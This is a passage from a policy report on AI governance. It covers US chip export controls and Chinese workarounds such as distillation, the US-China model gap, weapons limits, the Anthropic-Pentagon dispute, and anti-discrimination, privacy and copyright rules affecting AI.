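Such a cluster would perform about 3×10^17 operations a second at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, took 4.2×10^24 operations, which the cluster could perform in a little over five months. It would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power at one foreign site to train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, but not enough for a training run on the largest scale.

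### Four ways around the controls

Smugglers can buy chips through front companies and ship them on. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, estimates that around 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024. The plausible range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

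Chinese companies can also stock up on chips before a rule takes effect. A government that spends months preparing a control gives buyers time to place orders, and the chips remain useful for years. The H800s that DeepSeek used remained just as useful after BIS banned further sales.

The third way was to rent chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. BIS says some broadly similar earlier arrangements were already unlawful, but lawyers at Morrison Foerster call its claims about them "contestable".

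Distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the computation used to train it, so the copier gets much of the benefit for the price of the questions, without moving any chips across a border.

American officials treat distillation as a major leak of AI capabilities to China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were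 helping to supply training data to Chinese developers.

Chinese officials reportedly defend distillation as a standard technique, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. It is less clear how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Chinese progress would suggest that the chip controls were working if it came from copying, but not if it was original.

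### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The largest gap is in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only a small part of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. But the combined share of 90 percent matches the figure Woodward and Rogoyski give for the two countries.

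The gap between finished models is much smaller. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index in November and December 2025, just below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for a 2026 model, DeepSeek V4. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. The developers could not have trained on the questions in two of those benchmarks. CAISI (2026) also judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to be behind the American frontier, though probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

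Other comparisons suggest that the gap has almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9 percent in May and a record low of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent, also described as a record low.

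These percentages deserve less weight than the figures in months. Stanford's gap in April was less than a third of Bloomberg's in May, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which tests the analyst picks. Scores also bunch together as models approach the top of a test. If one model gets 95 percent of the questions right and another gets 92, the difference is a poor guide to how they would compare on harder work.

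How close Kimi K3 comes to the leading American models depends on the task. Axios wrote that it had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). A week later, British and American government testers found it far behind on hacking, although it beat GLM-5.2 by 32 percent to 24 on a benchmark of attack code (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

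The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss. If so, the safeguards that American companies built against criminals may also have limited the hacking ability of a foreign developer's model.

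There is some evidence that the gap narrowed during 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so this lag roughly indicates how far behind they are, although the comparison is not strictly between countries.

### Have the chip controls caused the gap?

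None of these figures can show how large the gap would have been without controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule. American companies also had more money and an earlier start. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent access abroad to much of the computing hardware they could not import.

The best direct evidence comes from the Chinese companies. The Business Times reported on 26 November, citing people familiar with Moonshot, that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. If the interval grew to a year and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed. A company that was seven months behind its American rivals would be 13 months behind after one year, provided the Americans kept their pace. This forecast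 comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Each release may also bring a larger improvement if the company spends longer on it.

Z.AI has already fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the launch from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the affected companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes the pressure on Chinese firms to both the US government and American companies. Part of the slowdown therefore came from private firms protecting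 their products rather than from the chip controls.

One way Chinese developers can adapt is to use computation more efficiently, and they have done this impressively. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking needed about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet it scored about 145 on the index, against 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. CAISI compared the running costs of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of them, and the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

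Efficient methods weaken the controls but don't eliminate their effect. American companies can also use these methods, including those that Chinese companies publish, and can run them on far more chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that GPT-5 used about 16 times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking. The cost of frontier development also grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a company with a fixed chip budget would after two years have between a quarter and a twelfth of what it needed to keep its relative position.

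The other way to adapt is to make chips at home. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Chinese chips, offered nearly twice the computing power of a leading Nvidia system with 72 chips but used almost four times as much electricity. China has enough electricity for this, but Huawei must make five times as many chips, and American controls on chip-making equipment limit how many good ones Chinese factories can produce. In the long run the controls may become less effective, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a guaranteed customer for Huawei.

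The November rule may also speed up American development. Asian data centres began approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones, The Business Times reported, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. Such a small fall could have other causes. But every chip that a Malaysian data centre can no longer rent to Alibaba is available to someone else, and American companies are obvious candidates because the rule exempts them.

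### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover Chinese companies that deploy restricted models overseas. It would exempt foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface, as well as technology that developers have already published in open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

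The exemption for online access is the reverse of the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June, which stopped foreigners from using a hosted model. The difference fits the two countries' commercial positions. Chinese companies are trying to win foreign users with cheap and open models, and the House Homeland Security Committee regards this as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. A control that kept know-how at home but let foreigners keep using the products would serve that strategy.

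The draft is unlikely to slow Chinese research much, because it concerns exports. It could inconvenience companies that run their models in South-East Asia, because they would need Chinese permission to install a restricted model there and might need an American licence for the chips. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters have to register shipments of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

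### Limits on AI in weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, at the United Nations since 2014. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any military power can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in late 2026. The group's working text would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the others, requiring human judgement and control.

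More than a decade of talks has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations. Russia was one of the three opponents, and the United States also voted against a similar resolution the following year. A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the states most able to build these weapons.

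Even a strict treaty on AI weapons would have little effect on frontier development. An engineer can adapt a general-purpose model for a drone long after it was trained, and the treaty would govern the drone. Weapons limits are therefore easier to reconcile with rapid AI progress than almost any other restriction on AI, yet the major powers still resist them.

Some companies have tried to set their own limits. Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons and later dropped the pledge. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and the company went to court.

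The government had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

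The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Almost any developer that updates or monitors its models has this ability. An army can reasonably worry about a contractor that could change a tool's behaviour during an operation. But the same reasoning would let officials punish any company that set conditions on military use, and other developers will have noticed what Anthropic lost by setting them.

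In this case the government penalised a developer for restricting AI. The June order did the opposite, because officials then thought Anthropic had restricted its models too little. Both times, the government wanted to decide for itself who could use a model and for what.

### Securing the state's own supply

A government that considers AI vital to its defence will want a secure supply of it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, partly because no American open-weight model was as good at the same price. It compared them to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which cost billions of dollars to remove. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Restricting a foreign supplier in this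 way leads directly to more AI development at home.

The most ambitious proposal for speeding up at home is a state-run project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what such a project would involve but takes no position on whether it should happen.

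A state project could also stop private ones. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can require companies to accept defence contracts and can direct the supply of materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if the government claimed most of the country's advanced chips, it could create a de facto ban on frontier training outside the project. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, though experts dispute whether it would work in practice without approval from Congress or the courts. Private laboratories would slow down, but a state project with most of the country's advanced chips and a mission to win a race would probably move faster than any of them.

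The same concentration of power would make a pause easier to order, because one board could halt everything. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving an expert board binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Leaders would also keep the option of abandoning the race. These safeguards would have to keep working in an organisation founded to win the race.

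### Does rivalry defeat restraint?

The race argument is that if AI will decide which country is militarily dominant, a rule that delays domestic developers gives an advantage to any rival that will not accept the same rule. American politicians and companies often argue this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

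In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the case for giving up regulation for the sake of national security depends on three false assumptions: that the extra speed will produce a lasting lead, that rules substantially slow innovation, and that the country will be safer overall without them.

Abiri argues against the prospect of a lasting American lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. These percentages overstate how much of the lead has disappeared, and Chinese models have remained about seven months behind for years. But Abiri's conclusion is still mostly right, because armies take years to buy new equipment and learn to use it, so a seven-month lead usually gives them little advantage. The lead would matter much more if AI began to improve itself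 quickly, because even a short lead could then grow.

For the same reason, restrictions on American models protect people only until an unrestricted rival catches up. DNA screening, which Abiri also defends, avoids this problem.

To argue that good regulation speeds up innovation, Abiri cites environmental standards, which he says helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD rather than killing the industry, and companies that report that good governance has streamlined their work. These examples support clear rules with stable requirements, but not an unpublished letter that takes a product off the market on a Friday evening. If he is right, his reply to the race argument also weakens the case of people who want regulation because it would slow AI down.

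Abiri argues that the third assumption fails over every time period. In the near term, deregulation leaves a country open to hacking and mass disinformation. Somewhat later it makes biological weapons easier to obtain, and in the long run it encourages both sides to deploy systems that neither can control. Only the last is an existential concern in the usual sense, so a government could accept most of Abiri's case on ordinary security grounds.

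Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. In 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules for generative AI that would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped this blanket requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri cites scholars who attribute the change to competition with the West, though he concedes that the evidence is circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private. If he is right, each government is relaxing its rules partly because it expects the other to do so.

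A lead could also allow a country to slow down. A country that is seven months ahead can stop for six months and still be in front, provided its rival doesn't speed up in the meantime. Chip controls would then give American developers time to be careful, and tighter controls would give them more. This is the best argument for restricting rivals' access to chips while slowing down at home. But American officials have generally defended the controls as a way to keep the lead, and companies that compete with one another as well as with China have little reason to slow down unless a government makes them all stop together.

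Rivals can also have security reasons to accept the same limits. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, lists four dangers on which the major powers increasingly agree: cyber escalation (including attacks on nuclear command systems), help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. China's technical standards and South Korea's AI law also single out advanced systems near 10^26 operations, as California does. The article argues that governments usually start with narrow measures like these and build wider agreements on them.

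The planned protocol is a modest test of that theory. It would keep models from third parties that both governments fear, so neither would have to give up anything it wants for itself. An agreement to limit training would be much harder, because each side would have to trust the other to comply or verify that it was complying. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dedicated effort to develop verification technology, including mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce or confirm an agreed limit.

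As long as China needs American chips, the United States has something to offer in a negotiation and may be able to build monitoring mechanisms into the hardware both countries use. But chip controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, which American inspectors would find much harder to monitor.

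## Fairness: why rules against discrimination reach uses more than training

Unlike chip controls, rules against discrimination mostly apply after a system is finished, when a bank, school or employer uses it to make a decision about a person. The regulators who write these rules take fairness to mean that such decisions treat groups equally, regardless of race, sex, age or disability. The rules focus on hiring, credit, housing, education, insurance and policing.

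American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. "Disparate treatment" means deliberately using a person's race or sex against them. "Disparate impact" means that a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without a good business reason. AI tools often raise the problem of disparate impact. A developer can delete race from the data and still produce a tool that relies on postcodes, which partly reveal race.

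### The four-fifths rule

Four US federal agencies adopted the best-known numerical test for disparate impact in their 1978 guidelines on hiring. The test compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

Suppose an AI tool screens 100 women and 100 men for a job, and 30 of the women and 50 of the men get an interview:

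$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

This is below 0.8, so the employer has to justify the tool. At least 40 women would have had to get an interview for it to pass. Failing the test does not make the tool illegal, because the employer can still show that it measures something the job requires. The rule is also unreliable with small numbers. If three out of ten women and five out of ten men got interviews, the ratio would be the same 0.6, but chance could easily produce that result.

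In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on discrimination at work, explained in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how existing requirements might apply to AI hiring tools. But on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November, according to the National Law Review.

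Employers still have a reason to do the calculations. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will remain even without the guidelines. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and rejected applicants can sue regardless of the agencies' views.

### Why nobody can certify a general model as fair

An impact ratio measures the results of one employer using one tool on one set of applicants, so the same tool could pass at a hospital and fail at a building firm. A regulator would therefore struggle to certify the model itself, even without the current disagreement about how to measure fairness.

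The disagreement became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled about 45 percent of Black people as higher risk, but only 23 percent of white people. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides were largely right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why, using a relation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

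$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

- *p* is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk label anyway.

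Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both.

| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Others with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label if they belong to group A. Better engineering can shrink this gap but cannot close it unless the predictions become perfect or the two groups reoffend equally often. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then one of the other two measures would differ between the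 groups, and the tool would treat people differently because of their group. The value of *p* may also be wrong, because courts have data on arrests rather than crimes, and police may watch one neighbourhood more closely than another.

Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on the decision. A false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. In cancer screening, a false positive usually leads to another test, while a false negative can be fatal. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which decisions it will be used for or which population it will be applied to, because customers choose both.

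Developers can still find and reduce some biases before release. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, gave three language models real CVs and varied the names. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests. A developer can train against this defect, but an employer that then writes its own instructions and chooses its own cut-off could bring the bias back, so a rule on the model alone would not be enough.

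### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was early to use the impact ratio to regulate AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary with the impact ratios by sex and race, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant in court. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

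In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have been exempt, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, and one with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Wright and colleagues could not tell which employers were exempt and which were ignoring the law.

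The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly here because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

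### Europe's high-risk rules and their postponement

The EU's AI Act applies its anti-discrimination duties to a list of "high-risk" uses in Annex III. The list includes systems for filtering job applications, scoring credit, admitting students, pricing life and health insurance, judging eligibility for public benefits, and assessing whether someone is likely to commit a crime. Almost every entry begins "AI systems intended to be used". The list covers a bank's system for scoring borrowers, but the Act exempts a system for detecting financial fraud, even if both run on the same model.

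Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. A company that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the legal "provider" and take on these duties. The duties therefore cover training, but mainly the training of systems for the listed purposes.

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and that compliance would have cost more than expected. The European Parliament approved the change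 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The dates for the separate duties on general-purpose models did not change, as HaystackID notes.

The postponement may protect some products for longer than 16 months. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that system afterwards with no additional obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor of hiring software therefore has a reason to launch by November 2027. The advantage will last longer for products that stay the same for years than for those their makers keep redesigning.

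The amendment also eased a conflict between privacy and fairness. Checking whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires knowing who belongs to that group, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data in exceptional cases to correct bias. The new version extends this permission to the companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

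In the same regulation, the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Even this ban does not restrict development. According to its preamble, it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A provider breaks the rule by putting a system on the market for producing the banned images, or without reasonable safeguards against producing them.

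### How Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Colorado went further than any other American state. Its 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state first delayed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Enterprise DNA. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws then singled out the Act as "excessive State regulation" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

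On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law. The company argued that the law "severely burdens" the development of AI tools and breaches the First Amendment by making developers build the state's preferred views into their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It had never intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law.

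The Justice Department (2026) relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that Colorado would make companies prevent even unintentional differences between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The objection raises a real difficulty, despite the department's heated language about "woke DEI ideology". As the example of groups A and B shows, a developer may be able to equalise one measure only by applying different standards to different groups, which courts treat with the most suspicion under equal protection law. But the objection is narrower than the department suggests, because a developer can often reduce a disparity by dropping a useless criterion or collecting better data, without considering anyone's race when making the decision.

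Colorado's legislators did not wait for a ruling. They introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) identifies the main loss: the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out what remains for tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services:

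- Developers must give their customers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and human review.
- The customers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, they must explain the tool's role within 30 days.
- The person can correct factual errors in the data and ask a human to reconsider.
- Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

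The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide blame between developer and user when someone sues under older discrimination law. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's October draft of the detailed rules kept that date, but his office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise binds nobody, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

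The lawsuit may not be over. The court told xAI to file a new motion or complaint, if necessary, within 28 days of final regulations or a replacement law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could still delay the new law, whereas EPIC, a privacy group, thought the changes might leave xAI with few objections. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the new law's starting date.

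California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day but cover only software that replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law also covers software that guides it. If a recruiter uses a tool's ranking but understands it, weighs other information and has the authority to overrule it, California's rules don't apply but Colorado's law can. California does define what the human must do, which makes it harder for an employer to avoid the rules by having someone click "approve". Neither state bans training or selling a more capable model.

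### The order against "woke AI"

While Colorado was trying to make AI treat groups more equally, the federal government promoted a different idea of fairness. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and indicating when the answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer does not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders.

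On this view, a developer is unfair if it adjusts a model's answers to make them more equal, but under Colorado's original law, a developer could have broken its duty by failing to adjust a tool with unequal results. The Federal Trade Commission has sharpened this conflict with a proposed policy statement, in which it warns that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that as late as July 2026 an administration proposal still named Colorado's law as a target, although the state had already repealed it.

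The order works through procurement, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. Unlike most fairness rules, it applies to general-purpose models, because agencies buy them. But a seller can comply largely by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model and its test results, and could give federal customers a version with different instructions. Neither requires a new training run. The larger risk for a company is breaking the terms, which could lose it the contract and make it pay for removing its model.

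Neutrality is about as hard to certify as equality between groups. People disagree about which answers are partisan, and an official who dislikes a company could find a biased answer from almost any model. The order therefore gives the government some influence over what models say but little over how capable they become.

### When privacy and copyright reached general models

Rules on fairness to individuals and creators have affected general models more directly than rules against discrimination, because they cover the data that developers train on. European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal information, including online posts. Copyright law may require permission to copy books, articles and songs. Both can in principle apply to a model before anyone decides what to use it for.

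| Case | What stopped | For how long | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Service to Italian users | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | OpenAI kept serving other countries |
| Google's chatbot Bard in the EU | Launch | 10 May to 13 July 2023 | Google offered Bard in about 180 countries and territories |
| Meta and Europeans' public posts | Training on those posts | 14 June 2024 to 27 May 2025 | Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 |
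| Grok and Europeans' posts on X from May to July 2024 | Training on those posts | Permanently | xAI released Grok 3 |
| Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic | Keeping pirated books | Permanently | Anthropic released new Claude models |

Italy's data protection authority acted because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data, and because ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users rather than contest the order. To restore access, it added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age check, but it did not have to retrain the model.

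In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries after the suspension began. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. Two days is a short period for judging productivity, but the recovery suggests that a national block on an online service is easy to get around.

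Google released Bard late in the EU because its Irish regulator said it had not provided enough information about privacy. Meta later chose to withhold finished models. After complaining of unpredictable European regulation, it excluded people and companies based in the EU from its September 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, which Americans could download at once. This restricted Europeans' access to the models but did not delay their development.

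Meta's pause on European posts is a better test because it restricted training. It lasted more than eleven months and ended after European regulators clarified the law and a German court refused to block Meta's plans. But the posts were only one of many sources of data. Meta released two generations of Llama without them, and Grok 3 became one of the three models on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models without the European posts may have been worse at European languages and culture. That would be a real loss, but those skills are a small part of general capability.

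Copyright law could restrict training more, because books and journalism are valuable training data in every country. American courts have so far mostly limited how developers obtain the material. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models. The settlement was a record, but it was less than an eighth of the $13 billion Anthropic raised in a single funding round that month.

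Other judges have been less friendly to developers. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had made the wrong arguments, but suggested that training without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. Smaller companies can't afford a settlement like Anthropic's. Ross Intelligence, which was building an AI tool for legal research, closed in early 2021 because it could not afford its lawsuit with the publisher Thomson Reuters. The court ruled on the main copyright question four years later.

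Destroying the model would be the most far-reaching remedy. The New York Times asked for this when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and privacy law has a small precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. A similar order against a frontier developer could undo months of training, although the developer would keep its chips, its staff and most of what they had learned.

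## Jobs, children and data centres: public opposition as a source of restrictions

Public opposition to AI begins with people who have a complaint of their own, whether or not they have an opinion on human extinction. They include truck drivers who expect to lose their jobs, parents worried about chatbots, illustrators whose pictures companies used to train AI, and families living next to planned data centres. Most of the security restrictions, by contrast, began with national officials who had seen a test result or an intelligence warning.

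### How separate complaints become one demand

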